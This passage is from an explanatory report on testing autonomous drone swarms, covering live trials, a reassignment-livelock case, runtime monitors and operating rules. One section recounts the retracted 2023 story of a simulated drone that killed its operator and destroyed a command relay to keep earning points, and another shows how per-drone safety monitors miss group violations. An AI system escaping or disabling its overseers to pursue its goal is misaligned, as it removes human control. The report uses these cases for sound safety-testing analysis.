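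Even messaging and avoidance between real and virtual aircraft work only if somebody builds the connection. The OFFSET team that Brown and Adams studied could fly both kinds in the same mission, and its control software treated them alike. But the virtual aircraft were not affected by congestion and did not cause any for the real ones. Adding a hundred virtual aircraft would have made the swarm larger on the commander's display without making the launch zone more congested.

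### How TACE mixes real and simulated vehicles

Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance*, describe a more interactive arrangement. Their system, Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex, Interactive Environments (TACE), comes from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. It works in a loop:

1. Software on the ground simulates other vehicles, friendly or hostile. It leaves out those that the real aircraft could not detect and sends data on the rest to the aircraft by radio.
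2. A program on the aircraft models its sensors in more detail and passes the resulting detections to the autonomy software, as if they had come from the real sensors.
3. The autonomy software responds, and the real aircraft changes course.
4. The aircraft sends its new position to the ground, where the simulated vehicles react to it.

The aircraft also carries a safety program called the Watchdog. Before a flight, the test director sets limits such as a boundary, a no-go area, a maximum bank angle and a minimum distance from other live aircraft. If the aircraft breaks a limit, the Watchdog takes control from the autonomy software and commands the autopilot directly, usually to fly to a holding point. Because the Watchdog runs on board, it still works when the radio link to the ground fails.

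*Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) reports later trials at Edwards Air Force Base, where engineers put the Watchdog on its own processor so that a fault in the autonomy software could not disable it. They flew ten test scenarios of increasing difficulty. In one, two small aircraft searched together for a simulated ground vehicle. When one detected it, the other came to help and got too close. The Watchdogs stopped the tracking and sent the aircraft to different holding points.

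The ten scenarios tested whether the safety system responded correctly when an aircraft broke a limit. They provide good evidence that the override worked in those situations, but they did not test whether two aircraft searched better than one.

The two-aircraft scenario also shows a difficulty in testing swarms, because the override stopped the aircraft while they were cooperating as intended. The search drones could have the same problem whenever several gather for a second look. Giving each drone its own altitude would help if the safety limit accounts for height.

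Testers also have to decide how to count flights in which the Watchdog overrides a drone. Discarding them will probably remove the flights with the most crowding, which makes the swarm look better than it is. But if they are kept, the results will include the effects of the override, which took a drone out of the search and changed what its neighbours did next. The safest course is to report every override and calculate the results both with and without those flights.

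### What large live trials have measured

A demonstration shows that a group can do something at least once. The Department of Defense distinguishes traditional tests, which check a system against specifications, from experiments, which explore what the system can do and may not have fixed success criteria. Most published live flights of large swarms are demonstrations or experiments.

In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighters released 103 Perdix micro-drones over China Lake, California. The Department of Defense said the drones had shown collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and "self-healing", meaning the group adjusts when drones join or leave. Defense Daily's *DoD Office Launches Swarm Of 103 Micro UAVs* describes a video of the drones flying in a line, a horseshoe and a circle. The department also reported that the hardware survived release at Mach 0.6 and minus 10 degrees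 Celsius.

Before the trial, a fighter first released Perdix drones in 2014, and a swarm of twenty flew in Alaska the following year, according to the Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet*. Neither the announcement nor the fact sheet gives a success rate, the number of drones lost or a result that would have counted as failure. The trial was a demonstration, and confirming the self-healing would have required the team to remove drones deliberately and compare the group's performance with that of drones on fixed routes.

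The Naval Postgraduate School published more useful figures from a flight of 50 fixed-wing aircraft at Camp Roberts, California. The flight took place on 27 August 2015, five weeks after the same team had flown 30 (U.S. Navy, *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight*, 2015). Chung, Clement and colleagues (2016) explain in *Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs* that the team prepared 68 aircraft because it expected to need four for every three that flew. The team launched 51, landed one manually after it behaved abnormally, and kept the other 50 in the air together for 9 minutes and 45 seconds.

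The clearest criterion was the average time between launches. Each aircraft could fly for about 50 minutes, so the team needed to launch one every 30 to 45 seconds to leave time for the mission. It averaged 33.5 seconds, which met the criterion, but launching aircraft quickly is not a group behaviour.

Chung and colleagues did measure one group behaviour, in which 20 aircraft followed leaders in formation. They calculated the average position error at each moment as

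E(t) = (1/N) Σ ‖gᵢ(t) − fᵢ(t)‖,

where N is the number of aircraft, gᵢ(t) is the place where aircraft i should have been and fᵢ(t) is where it was. This is a sensible measure, but the researchers set no limit on the error, so the flight could not pass or fail on it.

They also recorded how many messages each aircraft received from every other aircraft, which could help to explain the group's behaviour. Each aircraft broadcast its position ten times a second. On the ground, most received six to ten of these a second from one another. When half the aircraft were in the air, almost no messages passed between them and those still waiting. After all 50 had launched into two separate areas, messages remained less frequent between the areas than within them.

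The message losses matter because each follower used its own information to choose the highest aircraft in its group as its leader. Aircraft with different information could choose different leaders and split the formation. Testing at several levels of message loss would show how much loss causes this.

The Naval Postgraduate School's ARSENL team flew its aircraft at separate altitudes, 15 metres apart. This was a sensible precaution, but it also prevented many of the close encounters that would make 50 aircraft harder to manage than five. The team later flew opposing groups against each other, including ten aircraft against ten, according to the school's *ARSENL Team Advances Team vs. Team Swarm Research*.

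OFFSET involved still larger groups. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) reports that two contractor teams used more than 300 air and ground vehicles in combined operations at the final exercise in November 2021. The announcement lists capabilities the teams demonstrated, but no pass criteria or failures.

Northrop Grumman's team brought 274 vehicles to the exercise: 158 quadcopters, 97 ground robots and 19 fixed-wing aircraft that take off vertically. The team's paper, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), explains that the exercise was meant to show whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles. It also reports that the team improved its original radio network after it had scaling problems at a 2019 exercise.

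During the final exercise, the team changed how aircraft with low batteries chose a landing place. It wrote the new software, checked it in simulation within two hours and used it the same day on more than 70 aircraft. This makes the evidence harder to combine, because the swarm followed different rules in flights before the change. A new landing rule can also send many aircraft to the same place at once.

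The other team, from Raytheon BBN, had planned for 250 vehicles and ended up with 183. Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* reports that one person directed 130 robots. In the session that Brown and Adams analysed, the team placed 91 vehicles in the launch zone and deployed 74. Anyone comparing swarm trials should check whether a headline number refers to vehicles that a team owned, prepared, launched or had in the air together.

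Brown and Adams tested the hypothesis that live and simulated deployments with the same vehicles and plan would have similar congestion. They compared an hour of the live exercise with 20 simulated runs. In both, some of the longest blockages occurred around the launch zone. But the simulated aircraft often blocked one another near a building where the real ones had no blockages. Mock defences around the building, which the simulator did not include, had put the real aircraft out of action before they could get in one another's way.

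The live session did not test the swarm's own coordination in isolation either, because the human commander relieved congestion by stopping some vehicles and nudging others. Oregon State University's *One person can supervise swarm 100 robots study finds* describes how commanders rated their own workload every ten minutes. High winds disrupted another session. In others, the two contractors flew together without advance notice, and their data became difficult to tell apart. Testers who want to measure a group effect should label every vehicle's data before the first flight.

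Recent combat use in Ukraine involves much smaller groups. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones* describes software that has worked in tests with up to 25 drones, although a typical mission uses three: one for reconnaissance and two as bombers. A person chooses the target zone and orders the strikes. The software determines when each bomber acts, based on its distance from the target, remaining battery and munitions. Success with 25 drones would show that the software can handle a group of that size, but not whether a larger group is better. To find that out, testers could compare one group of 24 with eight separate groups of three.

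RUSI notes that a 2007 study predicted that one person could reliably control at most five vehicles, and that one person can now control 100. This shows great progress in control, but not how much 100 vehicles benefit from interacting.

### Planning ten live flights

Suppose the search programme can run ten live flights of twenty drones each. If it prepares four drones for every three it needs, as the Naval Postgraduate School did, it must get 27 ready for each flight. Three teams working in parallel, at ten minutes per drone, would need an hour and a half to do this.

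Ten flights are far too few to repeat the comparison of success rates. If the true success rate is 80% for the swarm and 60% for the fixed strips, five flights of each would produce a statistically significant difference only about 3% of the time. Using all ten flights for the swarm would not measure its success rate precisely either. Eight successes would be consistent with any true rate from about 44% to 97%, at 95% confidence. Even ten successes would only support a rate above 74%. Supporting the required 90% would take 29 successes without a failure.

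The flights are much more useful if testers choose conditions in which the simulator predicts a large difference between the swarm and the fixed strips. For example, they could order five drones to land immediately after take-off. Under ideal conditions, the swarm would then cover 100% of the ground and the fixed strips would cover 75%. Testers would fly the swarm and the strips four times each, in random order, and measure the percentage of ground searched.

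If all four swarm flights cover more ground than all four strip flights, that is fairly strong evidence that the swarm method works better. There are 70 ways to split eight flights evenly between two methods, and only two of them put the four flights with the most coverage under the same method. If the methods were equally good, the chance of such a split would be 2 in 70, or about 3%. The testers could use the last two flights to block all messages between the remaining fifteen drones and see whether the swarm's advantage disappears.

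These ten flights would confirm the effect only for that pattern of failures in that terrain and weather, but testers could also use the recordings to check the simulator.

Live flights can also expose faults that the simulator leaves out, as long as the faults are common. A fault that occurs in a fifth of flights has an 89% chance of appearing at least once in ten flights, but one that occurs in one flight in fifty has only an 18% chance.

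## Making unintended behaviour rarer and measuring how rare it is

Suppose the developers stop the search drones from crowding around warm rocks by giving each target to a single drone. When a drone detects something warm, the drones nearby compare the resources each would use to take a second look, and the one that would use the least goes. If another drone can later do the job with fewer resources, the first drone hands the target over.

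The crowding stops. But in 12 of the next 1,000 simulated searches, two drones hand the same target back and forth until the search ends, and neither reaches it. The testers notice because both drones go more than five minutes without searching new ground, which breaks one of the swarm's requirements. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *CC-OPI*, call this repeated handover a reassignment livelock, meaning activity that never makes progress.

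### Reproducing the behaviour

The testers first rerun one of the 12 searches with the same software, settings and random numbers. If the drones behave differently this time, the computer may have handled their messages in a different order, and the testers will need to record that order and replay it. They then simplify the search by removing the wind, the other targets and the other 18 drones, one at a time. The two drones still pass the target back and forth in calm air with a single rock, so each further test takes seconds. (After a live flight, testers cannot recreate the weather, but they can feed the recorded positions and messages into the simulator.)

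The cause cannot be determined from the drones' tracks, but measurement errors are an obvious possibility. In *Real-Time Multi-UAV Task Assignment in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments* (2009), Bertuccelli, Choi and colleagues simulated two drones and three targets, with random errors in each target's estimated value. The software reassigned the drones whenever new measurements changed the ranking of the targets. One drone kept turning between targets, which the researchers call "churning", and finally settled on the wrong one.

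The testers can check whether churning is the cause by setting the measurement errors to zero. In this case the drones behave as before, so the cause must be something else.

### Recording what each drone decided

The Department of Defense recommends cognitive instrumentation, meaning built-in tools that record what an autonomous system detected, how it represented its surroundings and how it reached each decision. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) divides a machine's decisions into perception, reasoning and selection. It explains that testers need such records because an error in any of the three can produce the same outward behaviour.

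Their example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Before investigators finished their work, several explanations were possible, each requiring a different repair. The software might have mistaken the pedestrian for a harmless object, or predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time. It might also have recognised the danger and left the braking to the human driver.

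For the two search drones, the useful record is the total time each one calculated, which is its flying time to the target plus the time it needs to finish jobs it has already accepted. A second look takes 30 seconds, and the drones compare their totals every five seconds.

| Time | Who has the target | Drone 4's cost | Drone 9's cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Nobody | 15 | 25 | Drone 4 takes it |
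| 5 s | Drone 4 | 10 + 30 = 40 | 25 | Drone 4 hands it to drone 9 |
| 10 s | Drone 9 | 15 | 20 + 30 = 50 | Drone 9 hands it back |
| 15 s | Drone 4 | 10 + 30 = 40 | 25 | Drone 4 hands it over again |

The error is in the reasoning. Once a drone accepts the target, its software counts the second look as an earlier job that it must finish first, which adds 30 seconds to its time estimate. Perception is correct, since both drones have the right position for the rock, and so is selection, since the target always goes to the drone with the lower estimate. A drone on its own would have reached the rock in 15 seconds despite this error. The loop occurs only when two free drones are close to one target, which is uncommon when twenty drones are about a kilometre apart.

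In a group, a drone's software can also work correctly but use an out-of-date message. The records therefore need to include every message each drone sent and received, timestamped by synchronised clocks. Otherwise testers cannot tell whether a drone failed to use a report or never received it.

The Department of Defense warns that recording requires extra engineering and produces large volumes of data, and that the records of AI components may still not explain their decisions. A search with twenty drones involves 10,800 cost comparisons, which is a manageable number to record. Camera data is much bulkier, so testers might keep only the minute before each alarm. They should also run some searches with the recorder off, in case it slows the software enough to change how the drones interact.

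Sometimes unintended behaviour comes from a bad setting, even though the code is sound. *Control Parameters Considered Harmful* (2021) reports an automated search that found 2,036 faulty configurations of one flight-control program. The researchers confirmed on real drones that 106 of them caused crashes or deviations from the flight path. That study covered single drones, but *CaRE* (2023) describes Swarmbug, a tool that looks for the causes of bad settings in swarm algorithms.

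### Changing the rule

Sparrow and colleagues sort problems into those that engineers can fix, those they can reduce only by making something else worse, and those that users must endure. The double counting is a mistake that developers can fix without giving anything up. Reducing churning involves a trade-off, because a drone that ignores small changes in cost will also react more slowly to real ones. Units may have to endure lost messages in a deep valley and accept limits on how they use the swarm.

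Bertuccelli and colleagues reduced churning by raising a target's score for the drone already assigned to it. In their example, the drones then settled quickly on the best assignment. The search drones could similarly hand over a target only if the other drone's cost is at least five seconds lower.

Suppose two drones start equally far from a target, and their estimates of flying time have a standard deviation of two seconds. After flying towards the target for five seconds, the first drone has a five-second lead. The chance that errors reverse the order at the next comparison is about 4%. Reassigning the target only if the second drone appears more than five seconds closer reduces the chance of a mistaken switch to about 0.02%. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for the Linear Assignment Problem* (2020) shows how to calculate how far the measurements can move before a different assignment becomes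 better. The drones can keep their targets until then, so the margin doesn't have to be chosen by trial and error.

A margin can also hide a mistake, which is a good reason to find the cause before choosing a remedy. A 20-second margin would have stopped drones 4 and 9 from looping without correcting the double counting, and the loop would have returned as soon as somebody lengthened the second look to a minute.

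Liu and Zhang added a lock that prevents other drones from taking a task once a drone has started it or is within 50 metres of it. They simulated ten drones with 30 tasks and a radio range of 250 metres. With the lock, the drones sent about half as many messages per completed task, and the share of tasks they completed on time rose by 1.2 percentage points.

An existing auction method without such protection transferred tasks a median of 660 times per run, compared with 19 for Liu and Zhang's full method. The two methods count transfers differently, so the true gap is probably smaller, but the auction method also needed more than twice as many messages per task.

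Liu and Zhang also prove that their method is free of livelock, but they define livelock as an unbounded series of transfers within one mission. Any method that makes a limited number of decisions in a finite mission would be free of livelock by that definition. Even the auction method's worst run, with 3,186 transfers, would qualify. A requirement for the search swarm should set a numerical limit, such as no more than three handovers of one target unless a drone fails.

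### Breaking the new version on purpose

A change that removes one behaviour can easily create another, as the fix for crowding did. Suppose the developers correct the double counting and also lock every target as soon as a drone accepts it. If that drone then crashes, the target stays locked and no other drone looks at the warm object, which could be the missing patrol.

A drone seldom crashes in the few seconds between accepting a target and reaching it, so ordinary retests would rarely show how the system responds to such a crash. Testers can use fault injection, in which they deliberately cause a failure and watch the response. The Department of Defense advises programmes to build an interface that lets testers alter sensor readings, insert software faults and override the controls.

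It pairs this with failure path testing. A failure path is a sequence of events that could lead to an error, and testers check that the system recovers or at least fails in a controlled way. For the handover rule, they could work through paths like these:

| Fault that testers inject | What could go wrong | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|
| The drone with the target crashes without warning | The target stays locked | The claim expires and another drone takes the target |
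| The handover message gets lost | Neither drone goes | The first drone keeps the target until the second confirms |
| The confirmation gets lost | Both drones go | One leaves when they regain contact |
| The drone's camera fails but its radio works | It keeps its claim and detects nothing | It gives up the target |

Simulations give some support to expiring claims. In *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026), drones claim places in a formation. The researchers proved that a destroyed drone's claims disappear within a limited time, and the simulated swarm repaired its formation after silently losing half its members. Methods whose claims never expired did far worse. Liu and Zhang's simulations do not test this danger, because none of their drones fail during a mission.

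Choosing the expiry time is another trade-off. If claims last ten seconds and a valley blocks messages for thirty, a second drone will set out while the first is still on its way. That wastes some flying, but it is much better than no drone going.

Testers then add the two-drone case to the regression tests, along with the crowding around the rock and the three drones that hover while giving way to one another. They should also compare how quickly drones reach real targets before and after the change, because a swarm could avoid handing sightings back by ignoring them all.

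### Why a monitor on every drone may not be enough

Some unwanted behaviour will remain after the fixes. Runtime assurance uses a simpler, trusted monitor, like the Watchdog on the TACE aircraft, to override the autonomous controller. According to the Department of Defense, this lets testers explore riskier behaviour safely and works with any controller that fits the monitor's interface. The boundary of safe behaviour is hard to define when it depends on many conditions at once. The monitor also uses computing power and must itself be tested.

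Drones 4 and 9 would not trigger a typical monitor, because they stay inside the search area, at safe heights and well apart. A monitor could catch this loop if it were programmed to count how often its own drone gave up the same target. But if the target passed round all twenty drones, each would hold it only once every 100 seconds, so no drone's count would rise quickly. A monitor on one drone cannot check other group limits without information about the rest of the group. For example, if a zone is limited to two drones and three enter, each of the three may have had permission.

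Monitors on separate vehicles can also cause problems in combination. Giacomossi and colleagues note that existing runtime assurance makes a faulty drone hover or land but does not inform the others, so its search area goes uncovered. They propose that each drone broadcast whether its navigation, propulsion and communications are normal, degraded or failed, so that healthy drones can take over its work. A drone with a failed radio cannot broadcast this, and in their design it returns to base. If a jammer cut off all twenty search drones simultaneously, their monitors would send them all back to the same place at once.

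The alternative to monitoring each vehicle separately is to monitor the whole group. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) simulated a reconnaissance team of three aircraft and a ground vehicle. The team broke three rules: its members together collected a prohibited combination of information about one site, exceeded a shared limit on radio emissions, and entered a sensitive zone without authorisation from elsewhere in the team. Monitors on the individual vehicles detected none of the violations, while a monitor that combined their reports detected all three.

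That result shows that the two kinds of monitor can differ, but not how often they would in practice. The researchers chose rules that no vehicle could check alone, and they used the full system's own fault-free run to define the correct answers.

The tests with lost messages are more informative. When the researchers deleted one report or jammed one vehicle, a simple central monitor wrongly gave the all-clear three times, while the full system never did. The full system numbered the reports so that it could detect a missing one, and it used a separate clock to detect when a vehicle stopped reporting. It returned "unknown" where evidence was missing. When the researchers removed either safeguard, the corresponding false all-clears came back.

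For the search swarm, a group monitor could count how often each target is handed over and, after the third handover, command the current drone to keep it. In a deep valley the monitor would often return "unknown", and an operator who saw that all day might stop paying attention. The monitor also could not send commands to a drone that was out of contact, so each drone should also carry its own simple limit.

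### What a clean record proves

The developers correct the double counting, and the testers run 300 new searches without seeing the loop. If the chance of a loop in one search is p, and the searches are independent, the chance of n clean searches in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

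The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 clean searches, the limit is 0.99%. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the record cannot rule out a loop in one search out of a hundred. At 1% per mission, the chance of at least one loop in 100 missions is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit per mission | Chance of at least one failure in 100 missions, at that limit |
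|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

Live testing soon becomes impractical. Three hundred live searches with twenty drones would take 6,000 drone flights. Sparrow and colleagues point out that the armed forces already field systems containing explosives when analysis puts the chance of catastrophe below one in a million or one in ten million. Supporting the first figure by testing alone would take about three million runs without a catastrophe, or more than 250 years of testing at 45 minutes per run. Giacomossi and colleagues' design is also hard to verify by testing. It works only if the monitor on each drone catches more than 99.91% of flight-critical faults, and to support that figure, testers would have to inject about 3,300 faults without the monitor missing any.

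Comparing the two versions of the software is easier. The old version looped in 12 of 1,000 searches. Suppose the new one loops in none of 1,000. If the change had made no difference, each of the 12 loops would have been equally likely to occur with either version, and the chance of all 12 occurring with the old one would be 1 in 4,096. So the change almost certainly helped, although the new version's rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If the old version had looped only three times, that chance would be 1 in 8, and a retest with no loops would be only weak evidence that the change helped.

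Testers can learn more from each run by creating the dangerous situation deliberately. In the old version, two free drones came close enough to the same target in about 1.2% of searches, so 300 ordinary searches would include only about four such encounters. Even if none of the four led to a loop, the failure rate per encounter could still be as high as 53%. If testers instead start all 300 runs with two free drones near a target and see no loop, that upper limit falls to 1%. Multiplying it by 1.2% gives a limit of about 0.012% per search, which would take about 25,000 ordinary searches without a loop to establish. The calculation depends on the simulator producing a realistic number of encounters.

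If one run fails, testers need 473 runs in total to support the 1% limit that 299 clean runs would have supported. If the developers change the software after the failure, the old runs no longer count, because they were runs of a different system. Testing repeated versions can also produce a misleading clean record. Suppose the developers produce ten versions, each of which still fails in 1% of searches, and test each one 300 times. The chance that at least one version gets a clean record is about 40%. Testers should therefore report every attempt and confirm the final version with new runs.

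### When 300 runs count for fewer

The formula assumes that each run is drawn independently from the missions the swarm will actually fly, but runs that share terrain are not fully independent. If 300 searches use ten maps 30 times each, and the map alone determines whether the drones loop, the testers have effectively tried ten cases and the upper limit is 26%. Liu and Zhang faced a milder form of this problem because they used the same random numbers for six swarm sizes. They grouped the results that shared random numbers when calculating uncertainty, and repeated their main comparisons with 30 new sets of random numbers not used in development.

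Shared software is a more serious problem. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, recounts how six F-22 fighters crossed the international date line in February 2007 and lost navigation, fuel systems and some communications at once. Because the six aircraft ran the same code, they were not six independent trials. No number of flights on one side of the line could have revealed the fault. Identical drones also share code, so one search by twenty of them does not count as twenty clean runs.

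A shared simulator has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the simulator leaves out whatever makes the drones loop, and that in this case real drones would loop in 2% of searches. This possibility adds 0.2 percentage points to the expected failure rate, and more runs in that simulator cannot reduce it. After 1,500 clean runs, the limit they place on the failure rate is about the same size, and testers would do better to spend their time on a second simulator or on live flights. A study of false GPS signals in drone swarms, for instance, used only two control algorithms and left out environmental noise such as wind, so more runs of the same kind would not show how the swarms behave in wind.

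A mathematical proof can help, but it also holds only under certain conditions. The drones that claimed places in a formation used a safety method that rules out collisions as long as each drone has a feasible safe area to move in. They still overlapped in 5 of 21,088 simulated runs. If the runs were independent and representative, the 95% upper limit on the overlap rate would be about 0.05%, or one run in 2,000.

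### The drone that supposedly attacked its operator

In mid-2023, news outlets around the world reported that a simulated US Air Force drone had killed its operator. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the service's chief of AI test and operations, had told the story at a conference in Britain. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying air defences, and the operator sometimes refused permission to attack, so it killed the operator. When its trainers penalised the killing, it destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's commands.

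The simulation never took place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that the Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, published a correction on 2 June saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and was describing a thought experiment from outside the military. The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone behaves or how often unintended behaviour occurs.

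It is still a plausible example of a badly chosen goal. Banning attacks on the operator would leave the drone with the same reason to prevent a refusal, just as a wide margin would leave the double counting in place. Developers would have to change the scoring so that the drone gained nothing from escaping control, then test whether it found a way around the change. Under the stricter definition of emergence, this would probably be a design error rather than emergent behaviour, because anyone who examined the scoring could have predicted it.

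Wood argues that if a real simulation had produced this result, it would have been a reason to investigate and repair the system, because testing exists to find such problems before anyone fields a weapon. Wood also warns that developers will learn to hide failures if every disclosed failure brings calls to cancel a project. That is a fair point about tests, but it does not justify continuing every project. Wood accepts that it may be impossible to reduce some risks enough, and that the programme should then stop.

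### What restrictions cost

Wood adds that armed forces want autonomous systems to find new ways of completing a mission, so some unexpected behaviour is valuable. Restrictions could remove it along with the faults. For example, banning all handovers would be the simplest way to stop the handover loop, but the software could then no longer assign a goal to a different drone. In *Fault Tolerant Dynamic Task Assignment for UAV-based Search Teams* (2024), this ability lets drones complete their search goals despite faults and low batteries.

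Liu and Zhang's simulations allow a rough comparison between strict, selective and minimal restrictions. Under the strict method, each drone has a fixed territory and can leave it only for urgent tasks, once it has no tasks left inside. Liu and Zhang's own method is the selective one. It penalises drones for taking distant tasks, but lifts the penalty when a task is close to its deadline and no drone has it. It also locks tasks that a drone has nearly reached. The two minimal methods are existing ones that reassign tasks during the mission without these rules.

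| Method | Tasks completed on time | Wasted flying, whole swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed territories | 72% | 77 km |
| Auction, no added restrictions | 71% | 55 km |
| Cost-based exchange, no added restrictions | 73% | 48 km |
| Liu and Zhang's selective restrictions | 79% | 45 km |

With fixed territories, the drones completed about as many tasks as with no added restrictions, but wasted more flying. Selective restrictions did better than both. So in these simulations, the objection applies to rigid territories but not to restrictions in general. However, the drones started well spread out and never broke down. If some had failed, fixed territories would probably have done worse, and the locks might have too.

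A comparison like this covers only the benefits that testers thought to measure. To look for other benefits, testers could have the search drones record every handover that the five-second margin prevented, then replay a sample in the simulator with the handover allowed. If most of the replayed handovers bring a drone to the target sooner, the margin is too wide.

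## Writing operating rules for undesirable behaviour that remains

Suppose that after all these repairs, testers find that when more than 12 search drones are in the air, some pass dangerously close to one another. The developers cannot correct this before units need the swarm, so somebody has to write a rule for it.

Operating rules for undesirable behaviour belong in the concept of operations. For each unwanted behaviour that testing has revealed and design has not removed, the document should state the conditions that cause it, how operators will recognise it, what they must do, and who accepts the remaining risk. A general warning to "take care when flying large numbers of drones" is inadequate because it includes none of this information.

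### Capping a flight at ten drones

The figures in this example are invented. The drones share one radio channel and take turns reporting their positions. Each turn lasts a tenth of a second, so each drone reports every 1.2 seconds when 12 are in the air and every two seconds when there are 20.

Two drones flying head-on at 20 metres a second each close at 40 metres a second. They start to turn when a report shows that they are within 80 metres of each other, and they need the last 30 metres to complete the turn. The report therefore has to arrive before they have closed the first 50 metres, which takes 1.25 seconds. Twelve drones report just often enough to meet this limit, but with 13, some reports arrive too late.

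| Drones in the air | Time between one drone's reports | Near-collisions per 100 searches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 seconds | 1 |
| 12 | 1.2 seconds | 1 |
| 14 | 1.4 seconds | 11 |
| 16 | 1.6 seconds | 27 |
| 20 | 2.0 seconds | 72 |

No drone would show a fault when flying alone, and a trial with five drones would look safe. The entry in the concept of operations could read as follows.

| What the entry must state | Entry for near-collisions |
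|---|---|
| Conditions | More than 12 drones share one radio channel, wherever they are in the search area |
| Signs | The display shows the number of drones in the air, and an alarm sounds when two pass within ten metres of each other |
| Action | Search with no more than ten drones. Up to two relief drones may overlap with the drones they replace, for at most three minutes. After two alarms in five minutes, bring drones home one at a time until six remain |
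| Remaining risk | About one near-collision per 100 searches, and a slower search. The brigade commander accepts both, and only the commander may lift the cap |

The cap on searching drones is 10 rather than 12 to leave room for relief drones. A drone with a low battery stays in the air until its replacement arrives, so a crew searching with 12 would exceed the limit at every changeover.

The cap doubles the minimum search time. Each drone searches two square kilometres an hour, so twenty drones need at least 30 minutes to search the 20 square kilometres and ten need at least an hour. If the missing patrol is equally likely to be anywhere in that area, the average wait before a drone flies over it rises from 15 minutes to 30.

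The cap also prevents the swarm from meeting its main coverage requirement, which is to search 95% of the area in 45 minutes. Ten drones can search at most 75% in that time. Meeting the requirement would take at least 13 drones, even if they divided the ground perfectly, but the radio channel can safely carry only 12. The programme therefore has to relax the requirement, shrink the search area or change the design.

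A commander might reasonably lift the cap. If one near-collision in ten ends in a crash, flying all twenty drones would lead to about seven crashes, and the loss of 14 drones, in every 100 searches. That may be acceptable if the patrol is freezing and nobody is underneath the drones. The entry lets the commander lift the cap knowing the risk, and stops a tired operator from lifting it by accident.

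### The other choices and what they cost

A cap on numbers is only one of the available restrictions. The table applies each of them to the same problem.

| Choice | Effect on near-collisions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limit numbers | Keeps position reports frequent enough | The search takes at least twice as long |
| Increase spacing | Gives each pair more room to turn | Drones cannot gather for a second look at a sighting |
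| Limit the area | None by itself, and packing the drones closer could make things worse | Some ground goes unsearched |
| Limit the duration | Fewer per flight, but no fewer per square kilometre searched | More flights |
| Keep other forces away | Protects helicopters and people on the ground, but not the drones | Rescuers wait outside the area |
| Require human approval | A person can approve extra launches, but not a turn that must start within 1.25 seconds | Slower launches and more work for the operator |
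| Add an abort rule | Ends the danger once alarms begin to cluster | False alarms cut searches short |
| Train crews | Helps them keep count and respond to alarms | Training time, and skills fade without practice |
| Do not use the swarm | Removes them | People search on foot, and the patrol waits longer |

A restriction that suits one behaviour can be useless against another. Limiting flight time does not help here because near-collisions are about as likely in the first minute as in the fortieth. It would help with a behaviour that worsens during a flight, such as accumulating position errors.

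An abort rule that sends every drone back to the launch site at once can recreate the problem, so under the entry they return one at a time.

Training operators requires no change to the machine, but its effect is limited. People tend to rely too much on automated systems, and *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that interface design contributes to this even among highly trained users such as pilots. The Department of Defense notes in its February 2025 guidebook that people differ widely in how much they trust such systems, and suggests that a programme could restrict who may operate one as well as train them.

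### Testing the rule on a busy crew

A rule reduces risk only if crews follow it, and they are most likely to fail to do so when they have other tasks. According to the guidebook, human monitoring must stay effective under heavy workload, fatigue and boredom, and testers should help decide how to measure this.

To test whether crews keep to the cap on drones in the air, testers can put typical operators at the real consoles and simulate the drones. Some sessions are quiet. In busy ones, a sighting arrives every half-minute, headquarters keeps calling and three batteries run low together. Other sessions come at the end of a night shift, or after two hours with no activity. The testers don't tell the crew that they are studying the cap. They record how many drones are in the air at every moment, how long the crew takes to correct a breach, and how many sightings it misses while counting drones.

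Suppose crews never fly more than 12 drones at once in 30 quiet sessions but do so in six of 30 busy ones. If workload made no difference, the chance of all six breaches falling in busy sessions would be about 1%. The recordings show that each time, a crew with several drones low on battery makes the mistake of launching four relief drones before any of the old ones has landed, which puts 14 in the air.

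The rule still helps. If all six of those crews kept 14 drones flying for the whole search, the busy sessions would average three near-collisions per 100 searches, compared with 72 for a full swarm. But that average is three times the rate the commander accepted.

The best fix is probably a technical override in the control station that blocks the launch of a 13th drone, so the crew doesn't have to enforce the limit. Testers should then repeat the busy sessions with a second crew and control station on the same radio channel, because each station might count only its own drones.

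### The 565 questions in the CNA study

Someone who writes operating rules by starting from known problems may not think to ask about a second crew. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) offers a much wider set of prompts. Working at CNA, a US research organisation that advises the Navy, the three reviewed hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. They turned the concerns they found into 565 questions, grouped under 13 "dimensions" ranging from legal accountability to training.

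During development, an engineer can turn one of the questions into a requirement by rewriting "can the system…?" as "the system shall…". Before an operation, a commander can use the questions as a checklist. A "no" means there is a risk that the commander must reduce, accept or avoid by not using the system. Stumborg and colleagues add that not using it may create other risks.

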